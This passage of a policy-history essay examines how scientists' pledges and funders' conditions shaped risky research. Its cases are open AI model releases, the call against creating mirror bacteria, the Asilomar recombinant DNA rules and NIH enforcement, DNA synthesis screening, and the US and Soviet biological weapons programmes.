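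In 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group that trained language models and released them openly. Meanwhile, leading companies were publishing less about their own models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety.

When a company announces a result but withholds the method, rivals still learn that the method works. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model with comparable results, described how it had trained the model, and let anyone download the weights.

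As of 2026, outsiders can download capable models from several developers and adapt them without asking anyone. A company that withholds its own model therefore denies them only the abilities that downloadable models still lack. Withholding research can still delay others at the frontier, where few have enough computing power to repeat the work. But developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a single release permanently undoes the effect of every decision to withhold a model of the same ability.

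### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each of these molecules. Nobody can make one yet, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

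In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and so spread lethal infections among people, animals and plants. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, argued that nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they were safe, and asked funders not to support attempts.

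The scientists who warned against creating mirror life published a long technical report with their warning and did not ask anyone to keep quiet. They wanted most research on individual mirror molecules to continue because it might lead to longer-lasting drugs. They hoped that nobody would ever create mirror life, since other people could copy the method once somebody had succeeded. This approach avoids having to keep a secret, but it requires every capable laboratory to abstain, including any that does secret weapons research.

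The 38 worked in many countries, including China, India, Japan, Singapore and Brazil. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Participants at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a similar statement. Others in the field were less sure. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports a poll of professionals who would conduct or regulate such research. Of those polled, 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure, but 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

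Funders acted before most governments did. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several US funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, including Renaissance Philanthropy, which announced its refusal in November 2025. Britain's public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but no major scientific body had declared one by February 2026.

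The US government went further on 20 July 2026, when it approved ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal support for several kinds of "dangerous" research. According to a Clemson University summary, these explicitly include creating mirror organisms. Like NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, the ban applies only to those who take federal money.

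Other governments and institutions are still working out what to restrict. Experts at a UK government (2025) roundtable wanted rules to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders could prepare the way for stronger government action. It has since convened an international *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which includes members from several Chinese institutions.

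No non-signatory seems to have said publicly that the call changed its plans. Ireland reports that projects with American, Chinese and European funding have scaled back or abandoned their work towards mirror cells, but does not say the warning was the reason. The people who clearly changed course are among the 38 signatories, and they did so before signing. By July 2026 no group was known to be working on mirror organisms, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, so there may have been no outsiders left for the call to constrain.

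Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who did not sign, runs a laboratory that makes mirror-image molecules. In the April 2026 article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He considers a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Others doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak and that some common antibiotics should still work.

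The call may face a harder test over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in every cell. A mirror ribosome would make mirror molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to build the ribosome. Giving it up would deprive a laboratory of a tool it could use, whereas the laboratory probably could not make mirror bacteria for at least a decade.

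## How the Asilomar rules reached laboratories that had not agreed to them

The molecular biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 asked colleagues to give up more than the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria did, because nobody could make mirror bacteria yet. Several laboratories were already planning experiments with recombinant DNA, and at least one scientist outside the group had begun work of the kind they wanted to stop.

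### The moratorium

In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met six colleagues at MIT to plan a conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Four more scientists joined them in signing the letter that *Science* published in July. The four included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had been the first to show that bacteria would copy spliced DNA.

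Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had not signed the letter. A month after it appeared, he sent its authors a 16-page memorandum, with hundreds of copies to other molecular biologists. In it he made his own pledge to stop his current work on new plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and not to start any of the deferred experiments with animal viruses. He gave up work in progress within weeks and named the letter as his reason, which is unusually good evidence that it changed what he did. But Curtiss already took the danger seriously and wanted some of the restrictions tightened, so he was easier to persuade than most.

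Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many doubted the danger or resented the announcement. Both had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, and they cite no survey or inspection for this claim. In such a small field, they would probably have heard about a violation that was published or openly discussed, but they might have missed one that was kept secret.

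An episode from the same years gives some reason for doubt. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, had made hybrid viruses that he thought might be dangerous. NIH agreed that he should share them only with scientists who signed a memorandum acknowledging the hazard and promising precautions. According to Fredrickson, a number of the signers broke the agreement.

The moratorium was easier to keep than Lewis's memorandum in one way, because it lasted only about seven months. It also did not cover some worrying experiments. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* only asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

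Some researchers who had not signed the letter may have stopped because of its warning rather than the signers' pledge. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Zinder's recollection that most early researchers in the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about handling microbes safely. Many had probably not considered the risk until they read the letter, and the signers' willingness to stop would have made its warning more believable.

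### What the meeting agreed

About 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries met at Asilomar in February 1975. Most were academics, but the group included scientists from Merck, General Electric, Searle, a US Army research institute and the Soviet Union, which had a secret biological weapons programme. They came as individual experts and could not bind their employers.

By the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Others feared that people from another specialty would write the rules for their research. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts might treat a laboratory accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the experiments. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined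 to agree on their own rules.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote just before lunch on the last day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording.

The agreement combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps microbes inside the laboratory with equipment such as filtered cabinets and airlocks. Biological containment uses bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and carriers for the new DNA, called vectors, that cannot easily move into other microbes. If a worker spills a flask or breaks a rule, weakened bacteria should still die. Berg and colleagues matched the two kinds of containment to the experiments roughly as follows:

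| Source of the DNA being added to bacteria | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal | Ordinary strains |
| Bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Low or higher | Ordinary strains, until safer ones were available |
| Cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | Low | The safest strains and vectors available |
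| Mammals and birds | Moderate | Strains and vectors shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| Animal viruses | Moderate | Strains and vectors shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory, with exceptions for some purified DNA |
| Highly dangerous microbes, or genes for toxins | Deferred | Deferred |

The meeting also deferred experiments with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. It allowed most of the virus experiments that the 1974 letter had stopped, but many remained on hold because scientists were still developing the weakened bacteria that the experiments required.

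### How NIH made the rules a condition of funding

NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA met immediately after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The rules applied to any federally funded work by Watson and Cohen, who had voted against the statement, and by thousands of scientists who had not been invited to the conference.

The committee then spent most of 1975 writing detailed guidelines. Most of the letters about a summer draft were complaints that the rules were too lax. NIH held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June. They had four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required bacteria weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million should survive outside the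 laboratory. EK3 required the same bacteria, plus feeding tests in animals to confirm that they were safe.

Fredrickson, who was then NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that in spring 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He had a reason to stress this, because he was explaining why he had issued the guidelines before completing an environmental review that the law appeared to require. But he was also admitting a weakness in an arrangement he admired. If he was right, the agreements held for about a year without a funder's full rules to back them.

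Unlike the promise, the guidelines could be enforced through research grants. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers were likely to comply because they knew they could lose their grants for a violation. Scientists who thought the dangers were imaginary had the same reason to comply as those who had voted for the rules.

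*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits the guidelines' success to researchers' willingness to pause exciting work and discuss it with outsiders. That explains how the rules came about better than why people obeyed them. The 1974 letter had asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and NIH set up the committee within three months. NIH might eventually have acted anyway, since it had created a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972. But the scientists' request clearly led to these particular rules, which NIH then used its funding to apply to people who had made no pledge.

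Other parts of the government took longer. In May 1976 Fredrickson's superiors agreed to ask President Ford to coordinate the federal agencies, but the White House did nothing at first. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to Ford in July, and he sent the instructions in September. The agencies that funded or conducted research readily agreed to use NIH's guidelines. A joint committee of the agencies then concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all private research.

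### Why companies submitted their plans

In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, some with heavy penalties. Scientists and their societies lobbied against the bills, with Cohen among the most active, and none passed. In late 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, instead told the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to companies.

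Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to NIH's committee, which also advised on safety in large-scale production. They had several possible reasons, but neither company left an internal memo showing which ones applied.

The companies had good reason to expect a law, at least until the bills failed. Eli Lilly also needed the FDA's approval to sell insulin made by bacteria. A company that had ignored a published federal standard would have been in a worse position in court if an accident hurt somebody. A favourable review could also reassure a town council or a worried neighbour.

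Patents gave companies a weaker reason to follow the rules. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application angered some colleagues, although Cohen and Boyer's promise covered only experiments. According to Yi, Cohen told critics in June 1976 that Stanford would require companies that licensed the technique to follow NIH's rules. The patent office did not issue the patent until December 1980, after NIH had relaxed many of the rules. Until then Stanford had no licence to withdraw from a company that broke the rules, although a company that expected to need one might have wanted to stay on good terms with the university.

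Companies also had a reason to stay away, because NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets and its committee normally met in public. The committee had to decide whether to close meetings about company plans. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans despite the risk of disclosure, which suggests they valued the review. Fredrickson believed the review helped them move from the laboratory to the factory without delay.

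### How the rules changed Genentech's insulin

Genentech's approach to making insulin is better evidence that the rules changed what an outsider did. In 1976 several groups were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin. The obvious method was to copy the gene from human DNA, but NIH's rules required a P4 laboratory for that, and very few existed. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech that year, did not want to work in one.

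In February 1977 he arranged for two chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. NIH had strict rules for human DNA because it feared that unknown viral genes might come along with the wanted one. A synthetic gene contained only what the chemists put into it, so those rules did not apply. Genentech announced in December 1977 that the method worked for a smaller hormone, and its team produced insulin the next year.

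Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan", which fits the timing and the cost of the alternative. The change did more than get around the rules, because it also removed the hazard they were meant to prevent. Yi argues that without Asilomar another group might have won the race.

Genentech took no NIH grants that would have bound it to the rules. But it paid for its early insulin work in Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which could not easily ignore the rules of the NIH, the main funder of biomedical research. The rules probably reached Genentech because it relied on scientists and buildings supported by federal money. A company with its own staff and laboratories would have been freer to copy the human gene directly.

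Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, another competitor, also needed P4 containment. It had to use a laboratory in Britain, where it managed to clone only rat genes.

### Two breaches and what they cost

Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF was also racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, began cloning the rat gene with pBR322, a vector he had obtained from Boyer's laboratory. He believed he was allowed to use it, but NIH had not yet certified it as safe. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February. They continued to study the clones and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene.

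The UCSF group eventually destroyed the clones and published an experiment that used a certified vector. It had finished that experiment only three weeks after NIH certified the vector, so some people suspected that the scientists had not done it as they described. The university investigated only after rumours spread. The allegations also raised doubts about whether UCSF could patent its work.

A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory around that time reported that among its young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, but evidently not everyone in his laboratory shared his concern. The funding condition did not prevent the breach either, although it gave the university a reason to investigate and the scientists a reason to destroy their results.

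The other well-known breach brought a heavier penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the permission he needed. An NIH inquiry found that he had violated both the DNA guidelines and federal rules on human subjects. NIH restricted his existing grants and, for three years, his ability to win new ones.

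A US town or state could not have punished Cline for what he did in Israel, but NIH could, because he still wanted its money when he came home. NIH would have had much less power over a scientist who had a private backer or was about to retire.

### The Cambridge ordinance

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 the Boston Phoenix, a local weekly, put the plan on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. After months of hearings, the city adopted rules in early 1977 that were somewhat stricter than NIH's. Cambridge's rules became law, although the National Library of Medicine states that no federal, state or local controls did so in the 1970s.

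Cambridge's rules applied to everyone working in the city, whoever paid for the research. They also covered the manufacture of products, which the scientists at Asilomar had mostly set aside. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that historians have paid too little attention to such local rules, and that the rules helped the biotechnology industry grow.

MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes Scheffler's evidence. Investors would pay for exciting research, but new companies also needed bank loans to build factories. Banks wanted to know that a town would still allow the work in ten years, and a clear ordinance made that easier to predict. Other towns near Boston passed similar rules, and developers and the state's biotechnology association came to support them. When Cambridge accidentally left its rules out of its published bylaws in the late 1970s, officials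 at the young company Biogen asked the city to put them back.

Biogen could have kept quiet and worked without the rules, so its request suggests that by then it gained more from the ordinance than it lost. The request does not show that the rules attracted companies to the area, since many founders worked at Harvard or MIT and wanted to stay near their laboratories. Some companies elsewhere, mostly in California, looked for places with fewer rules, and California also developed a large industry.

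The scientists' promise contributed to the ordinance by showing the public that experts were worried and by producing a system of containment that the city could adapt. But residents did not simply enforce what the scientists had agreed. Many people at Asilomar had hoped to keep politicians out of their laboratories, and Fredrickson later complained that their caution had provoked a "dangerous overreaction".

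### Britain and other countries

Britain responded to the 1974 letter before the Asilomar meeting. The Medical Research Council, the main public funder of British medical research, helped set up a working party under Lord Ashby, which reported in January 1975 that the research should go ahead with suitable containment. Sydney Brenner, one of its members, then helped organise Asilomar and argued there for using weakened bacteria.

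The British and American systems developed in parallel. NIH wrote a long code, whereas Britain started with a few minimum rules and let a central advisory group build on them case by case. By 1990 Britain's Health and Safety Executive regulated the work under statute, and the European Community was preparing directives that would require each member state to legislate.

NIH could not impose its guidelines on British scientists in general, although it did fund some European laboratories. Governments elsewhere probably acted because their own scientists had read the 1974 letter and wanted to resume the work it warned about. The letter is therefore a more likely influence on those governments than the American funding rules. It is harder to say what they would have done without the letter, because the technique was spreading quickly and someone else might soon have given a similar warning.

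### Were the rules cheap to obey?

Even if most laboratories complied, the rules may have had little effect. Many experiments required only precautions that a careful microbiologist would have taken anyway. The participants at Asilomar had said that standards should start high and change as evidence accumulated, so scientists could expect the rules to be relaxed. In January 1979 NIH exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Downs and colleagues argued that people readily comply with treaties that require little of them, and the same argument applies here.

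However, the rules burdened some universities and researchers. They stayed almost unchanged until the end of 1978, during some of the fastest progress in the history of biology. Universities had to build new facilities, and researchers who wanted to clone human genes could hardly work without a P4 laboratory. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the field by two or three years at most, but even a few months mattered to researchers competing to clone insulin.

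There is little sign of violations or avoidance where compliance was easy, but where it was burdensome, one group is known to have broken the rules, another to have gone abroad and a third to have changed its method. This is what one would expect if the rules limited people who wanted to do the work. It also suggests that compliance might have collapsed if the strictest rules had lasted much longer. In 1980 and 1981, even some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to replace the mandatory guidelines with a voluntary code.

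Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This apparent safety helps explain why obedience to the Asilomar rules was never tested for long. If the early evidence had shown a real hazard, NIH would have had to keep expensive rules in place for decades, while companies funded a growing share of the research.

### What the meeting left out

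The organisers excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the discussion. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology and who would control it, but did not invite him. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, whose members sent the meeting an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

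Berg and Singer defend the narrow agenda by saying that time was short and that it was too early to consider such speculative uses. That defence is reasonable for human genetic engineering, which was years away, but weaker for commerce. In May 1974 *The New York Times* had described bacteria that might make insulin, and Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the meeting. Most participants did not know about the application, but Berg did, and he worried that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety.

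The Asilomar scientists did not discuss commerce, so their rules suited small academic experiments paid for by the government and did not cover companies or factories. Discussing commerce might not have produced rules for it, because the scientists had no authority over companies, and an argument about patents might have prevented the agreement they did reach. A city council, several federal agencies and the companies' own interests filled part of the gap.

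The Asilomar rules left out weapons. Containment rules protect people from accidents, but a government can obey all of them while deliberately making a dangerous microbe. Army laboratories already had some of the best containment in the world. The biologists who worried about deliberate misuse therefore needed a different pledge.

### Buying DNA only from companies that screen

Most biologists no longer have to splice together every piece of DNA they need, because they can send a sequence to a company that makes it. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

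In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments, including one to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the industry's standard screening practices. A designed protein is only a computer file until somebody makes it, usually by ordering DNA that encodes it, so DNA orders are a natural place to check for dangerous designs.

The signatories' promise restricts their own purchases, but it might also constrain a supplier outside the consortium that wants their business. Suppose a company sells $10 million of DNA a year at a 20% profit margin, and screening would cost it $200,000 a year. Losing $1 million in sales would reduce its profit by the same amount, so if customers who insist on screening account for less than a tenth of its sales, it saves money by losing them.

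Many of the signatories probably already bought from companies that screen, because those companies dominate the market. Their signing would then take no business from a supplier that does not screen, though that supplier might start screening to win them as customers. Nobody appears to have shown that any supplier did so because of the commitment. The people who most want to avoid screening will not sign, and they can keep buying from the suppliers that screen least.

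Buying from a company that screens also doesn't guarantee that the screening works. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. The scientists' promise would do more good if it led suppliers to screen better as well as more widely.

As with Asilomar, a funder can reach far more buyers than a pledge can. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would have required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screened. It was due to take effect in spring 2025 and would have covered tens of thousands of scientists who had signed nothing. A supplier could still have ignored it by selling only to private or foreign customers.

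In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline and had still not released a new version in early 2026. No federal statute required DNA suppliers to screen their orders at that time. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill introduced early that year, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, including by suppliers whose customers receive no federal money.

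## Pledges against biological weapons and secret state programmes

Anyone can place a test order to check whether a DNA supplier screens its customers, but outsiders have no such test for a secret weapons programme, and a programme that stays hidden has no reputation to protect. A pledge by scientists elsewhere might still affect the programme by changing the minds of the officials who order the work or the biologists who do it. It might also convince those officials that rival countries had given up such weapons, which would remove one reason for having them.

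### The 1967 petition and the American renunciation

The United States ran a biological weapons programme from the Second World War until 1969. In September 1966 a group of American scientists began collecting signatures on a petition to President Lyndon Johnson about chemical and biological weapons, and they delivered it on 14 February 1967. More than 5,000 scientists had signed, including 17 Nobel laureates, according to the organisers' press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967). They wanted a high-level policy review and a clear commitment not to start using such weapons. They also objected to the riot gas and crop-killing chemicals that American forces were using in Vietnam. The petition shows how a government with a weapons programme responded to organised scientists, although it was not a pledge.

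Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, met the scientists who brought it. Hornig (1967) told Johnson the same day, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, that they had thought responsibly about the problem and were not just attacking the war. He suggested that Johnson publicly promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, except for riot gas and herbicides. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already agreed to similar wording but did not want to push it over the military chiefs' objections. Johnson's copy of the memo has no mark of approval or rejection beside either of Hornig's proposals.

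On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited future work to defence. Documents collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) show that scientists had some part in this. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent studies to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. The president's panel of science advisers recommended ending all offensive work and destroying the stocks. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel 2021), a history of the American programme, also concludes that outside scientific critics contributed to its end.

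The government had other reasons to give up biological weapons. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, calls Nixon's precise motives "obscure" and lists several pressures on him. A nerve gas test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had gone badly wrong, other countries were complaining about Vietnam, and a Senate committee had voted to cut the entire $16 million budget for offensive research. As with landmines, the government was most willing to give up the weapons it needed least. Biological weapons seemed to be of doubtful military use, and by November Laird himself wanted to keep only defensive research. Nixon did not give up riot gas or herbicides, which American forces were using, although the petitioners had wanted that use to stop.

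Meselson later gave a strategic explanation at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989* (1990). The United States could already kill people over large areas with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were cheaper, so they might let poorer countries or terrorists threaten the United States, and American research was showing others how to make them. On this reasoning, ending the programme made the country safer, whether or not anyone had protested.

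But scientists were among the people making that argument inside the government, so it is hard to separate their influence from the strategic case. The 5,000 signatures had achieved little under Johnson, and a few advisers with access to Nixon's staff probably achieved more because they could offer a reason that a defence official would accept. It is also unclear how much scientists influenced Nixon's decision three months later to give up toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson alone, while Wright points to complaints from Congress that Nixon had left toxins out.

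### A weapons programme with a civilian front

Around the time Nixon ended the American programme, the Soviet government decided to build a much larger one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971. The country had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but the work had stalled by the late 1960s, and one of its scientists recalled that military commanders had considered stopping it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, did the most to revive it.

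Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West after Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. Several scientists from the programme said he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain money and influence. According to one story, he said the Communist Party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but it fits what the scientists said about his motives.

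In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The year before, a secret decree had ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to the military. The country had a large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes, so new laboratories and fermentation plants did not look out of place. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover. Some of the latter belonged to Biopreparat, and others to the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture.

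In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police recruited some of the country's first weapons biologists by arresting microbiologists and putting them to work in special laboratories. Some stayed on willingly after their release. By the 1970s the state used less brutal methods. It was the only major funder of science, and party committees approved appointments down to the heads of laboratories, so a biologist who wanted modern equipment and a successful career had good reason to accept military work. Staff at the secret laboratories also had to attend briefings, which some found crude, where the KGB (the security service) told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

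Biologists in more open countries also joined such programmes. Guillemin (2006), in *Scientists and the history of biological weapons*, observes that political agendas can sway biologists as easily as anyone else. Tens of thousands of microbiologists worked in secret state programmes during the twentieth century. Guillemin attributes this partly to the large organisations that define scientists' duties, and partly to scientific method, which does not in itself require a moral judgement about the goal.

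The American programme recruited through ordinary professional ties. In December 1942 Ira Baldwin, a soil bacteriologist at the University of Wisconsin, went to a meeting in Washington without knowing its subject. There his mentor, the dean of Wisconsin's graduate school, said that he and other scientists had spent a year studying how to use germs as weapons. Baldwin joined them. Vogel finds that American microbiologists took part for reasons ranging from patriotism to money, and that prominent members of the profession helped discipline colleagues who dissented.

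A public pledge could give a biologist who had already signed it a reason to refuse an invitation to join a secret weapons programme. But a boycott can deprive a programme of labour only if people it might hire sign, and a promise by American biologists took no staff from Biopreparat. Soviet biologists who objected could not easily leave the country either. One who wanted to emigrate, Alexander Goldfarb, asked the Asilomar meeting for support, but the participants ignored him, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

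Secrecy also weakens a promise not to help weapons research "knowingly". Soviet officials divided the work so strictly that even Biopreparat managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. A biologist given one narrow problem in an apparently civilian institute might not know enough to refuse.

### What Soviet officials made of Western restraint

Soviet officials noticed the American renunciation. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial.

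Nixon's renunciation may have changed what the Soviet government was willing to sign. Until 1971 the Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. That spring it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and Wright thinks Nixon's decision may have been an important reason. The Soviet Union's secret programme grew during the same period.

Many people inside the Soviet programme seem not to have believed that the Americans had stopped. Smirnov probably told doubtful officers that the United States had merely moved the work to companies and universities, where it would be harder to see. The Soviet Union was doing something similar itself. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects.

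The United States gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Central Intelligence Agency also kept a small stock of biological agents in violation of Nixon's order. Congress exposed that stock only in 1975, so it cannot explain the Soviet decision, but the disclosure may have confirmed suspicions later.

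Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own reports that the Americans had really given up biological weapons. The renunciation could have made a secret programme more attractive to anyone who knew it was real, because the Soviet Union would have weapons that its main rival lacked, did not know about and had not prepared for.

American restraint may also have helped the programme's Soviet critics for a while. Some officers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case. Smirnov could answer them only by claiming that the Americans were lying. That claim would have been much harder to sustain if Soviet officers had been able to inspect American universities and companies. A verifiable promise might therefore have had some effect, even though the unverified one did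 not.

The Soviet Union would have had other motives for its programme even if it had trusted the United States completely. A significant proportion of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was the intended target, because the Soviet army feared China's much larger population. Ovchinnikov would also still have wanted money for biology.

Scientists' public warnings could encourage the weapons programmes they opposed. Theodor Rosebury, an American microbiologist who had helped start his country's wartime research, published an article and a book on biological warfare soon after the war, and later protested against such weapons. Some Soviet weapons scientists said these works did more than anything else to persuade their government to expand its programme in the 1950s. These scientists were recalling decisions they had not made themselves.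 Still, a government that reads a warning about how terrible a weapon would be also learns that the weapon might work.

At Asilomar, with Soviet scientists present, a working group proposed a statement that military applications were perhaps the greatest hazard and that a treaty should expressly ban the genetic alteration of microbes for any military purpose. The organisers had ruled the subject out and did not include the statement. Some participants objected, so Paul Berg offered a vaguer sentence that did not mention weapons and said that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

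An explicit statement could not have prevented the Soviet decision, which officials had made at least three years earlier. It might have made the work more awkward for participating Soviet biologists who cared about their standing abroad. But very few people had clearance for the programme, so the Soviet scientists at Asilomar may not have known it existed.

### The biologists' pledge of the 1980s

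The pledge that the Council for Responsible Genetics helped circulate was mainly a response to US military spending. American research on biological and chemical warfare fell to its lowest post-war level in 1975, then grew quickly under President Reagan. Wald wrote in *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?* that the Defense Department's biological warfare research grew fivefold between 1981 and 1987. The pledge's organisers said that funding for the Army's biological defence programme had quadrupled, but they may have counted a narrower budget or different years.

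The council had already opposed part of this expansion under its earlier name. In February 1985 the Committee for Responsible Genetics (1985) asked Congress to cancel a laboratory at Dugway where the Army planned to test protective equipment against airborne biological agents. It had about 60 endorsements by then, mostly from biologists. The committee argued that harmless substitutes would work for most of these tests, and that the laboratory would almost inevitably provoke similar research in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had already been expanding its programme for more than ten years, but the committee could still have been right that the laboratory would help Soviet officials justify the work.

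Signatories of the pledge stated that they opposed the use of their research for military purposes, but they promised only to avoid research and teaching that would "further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents". The organisers also sought signatures abroad and planned to present the names at the treaty's 1991 review conference, together with a call for stronger verification.

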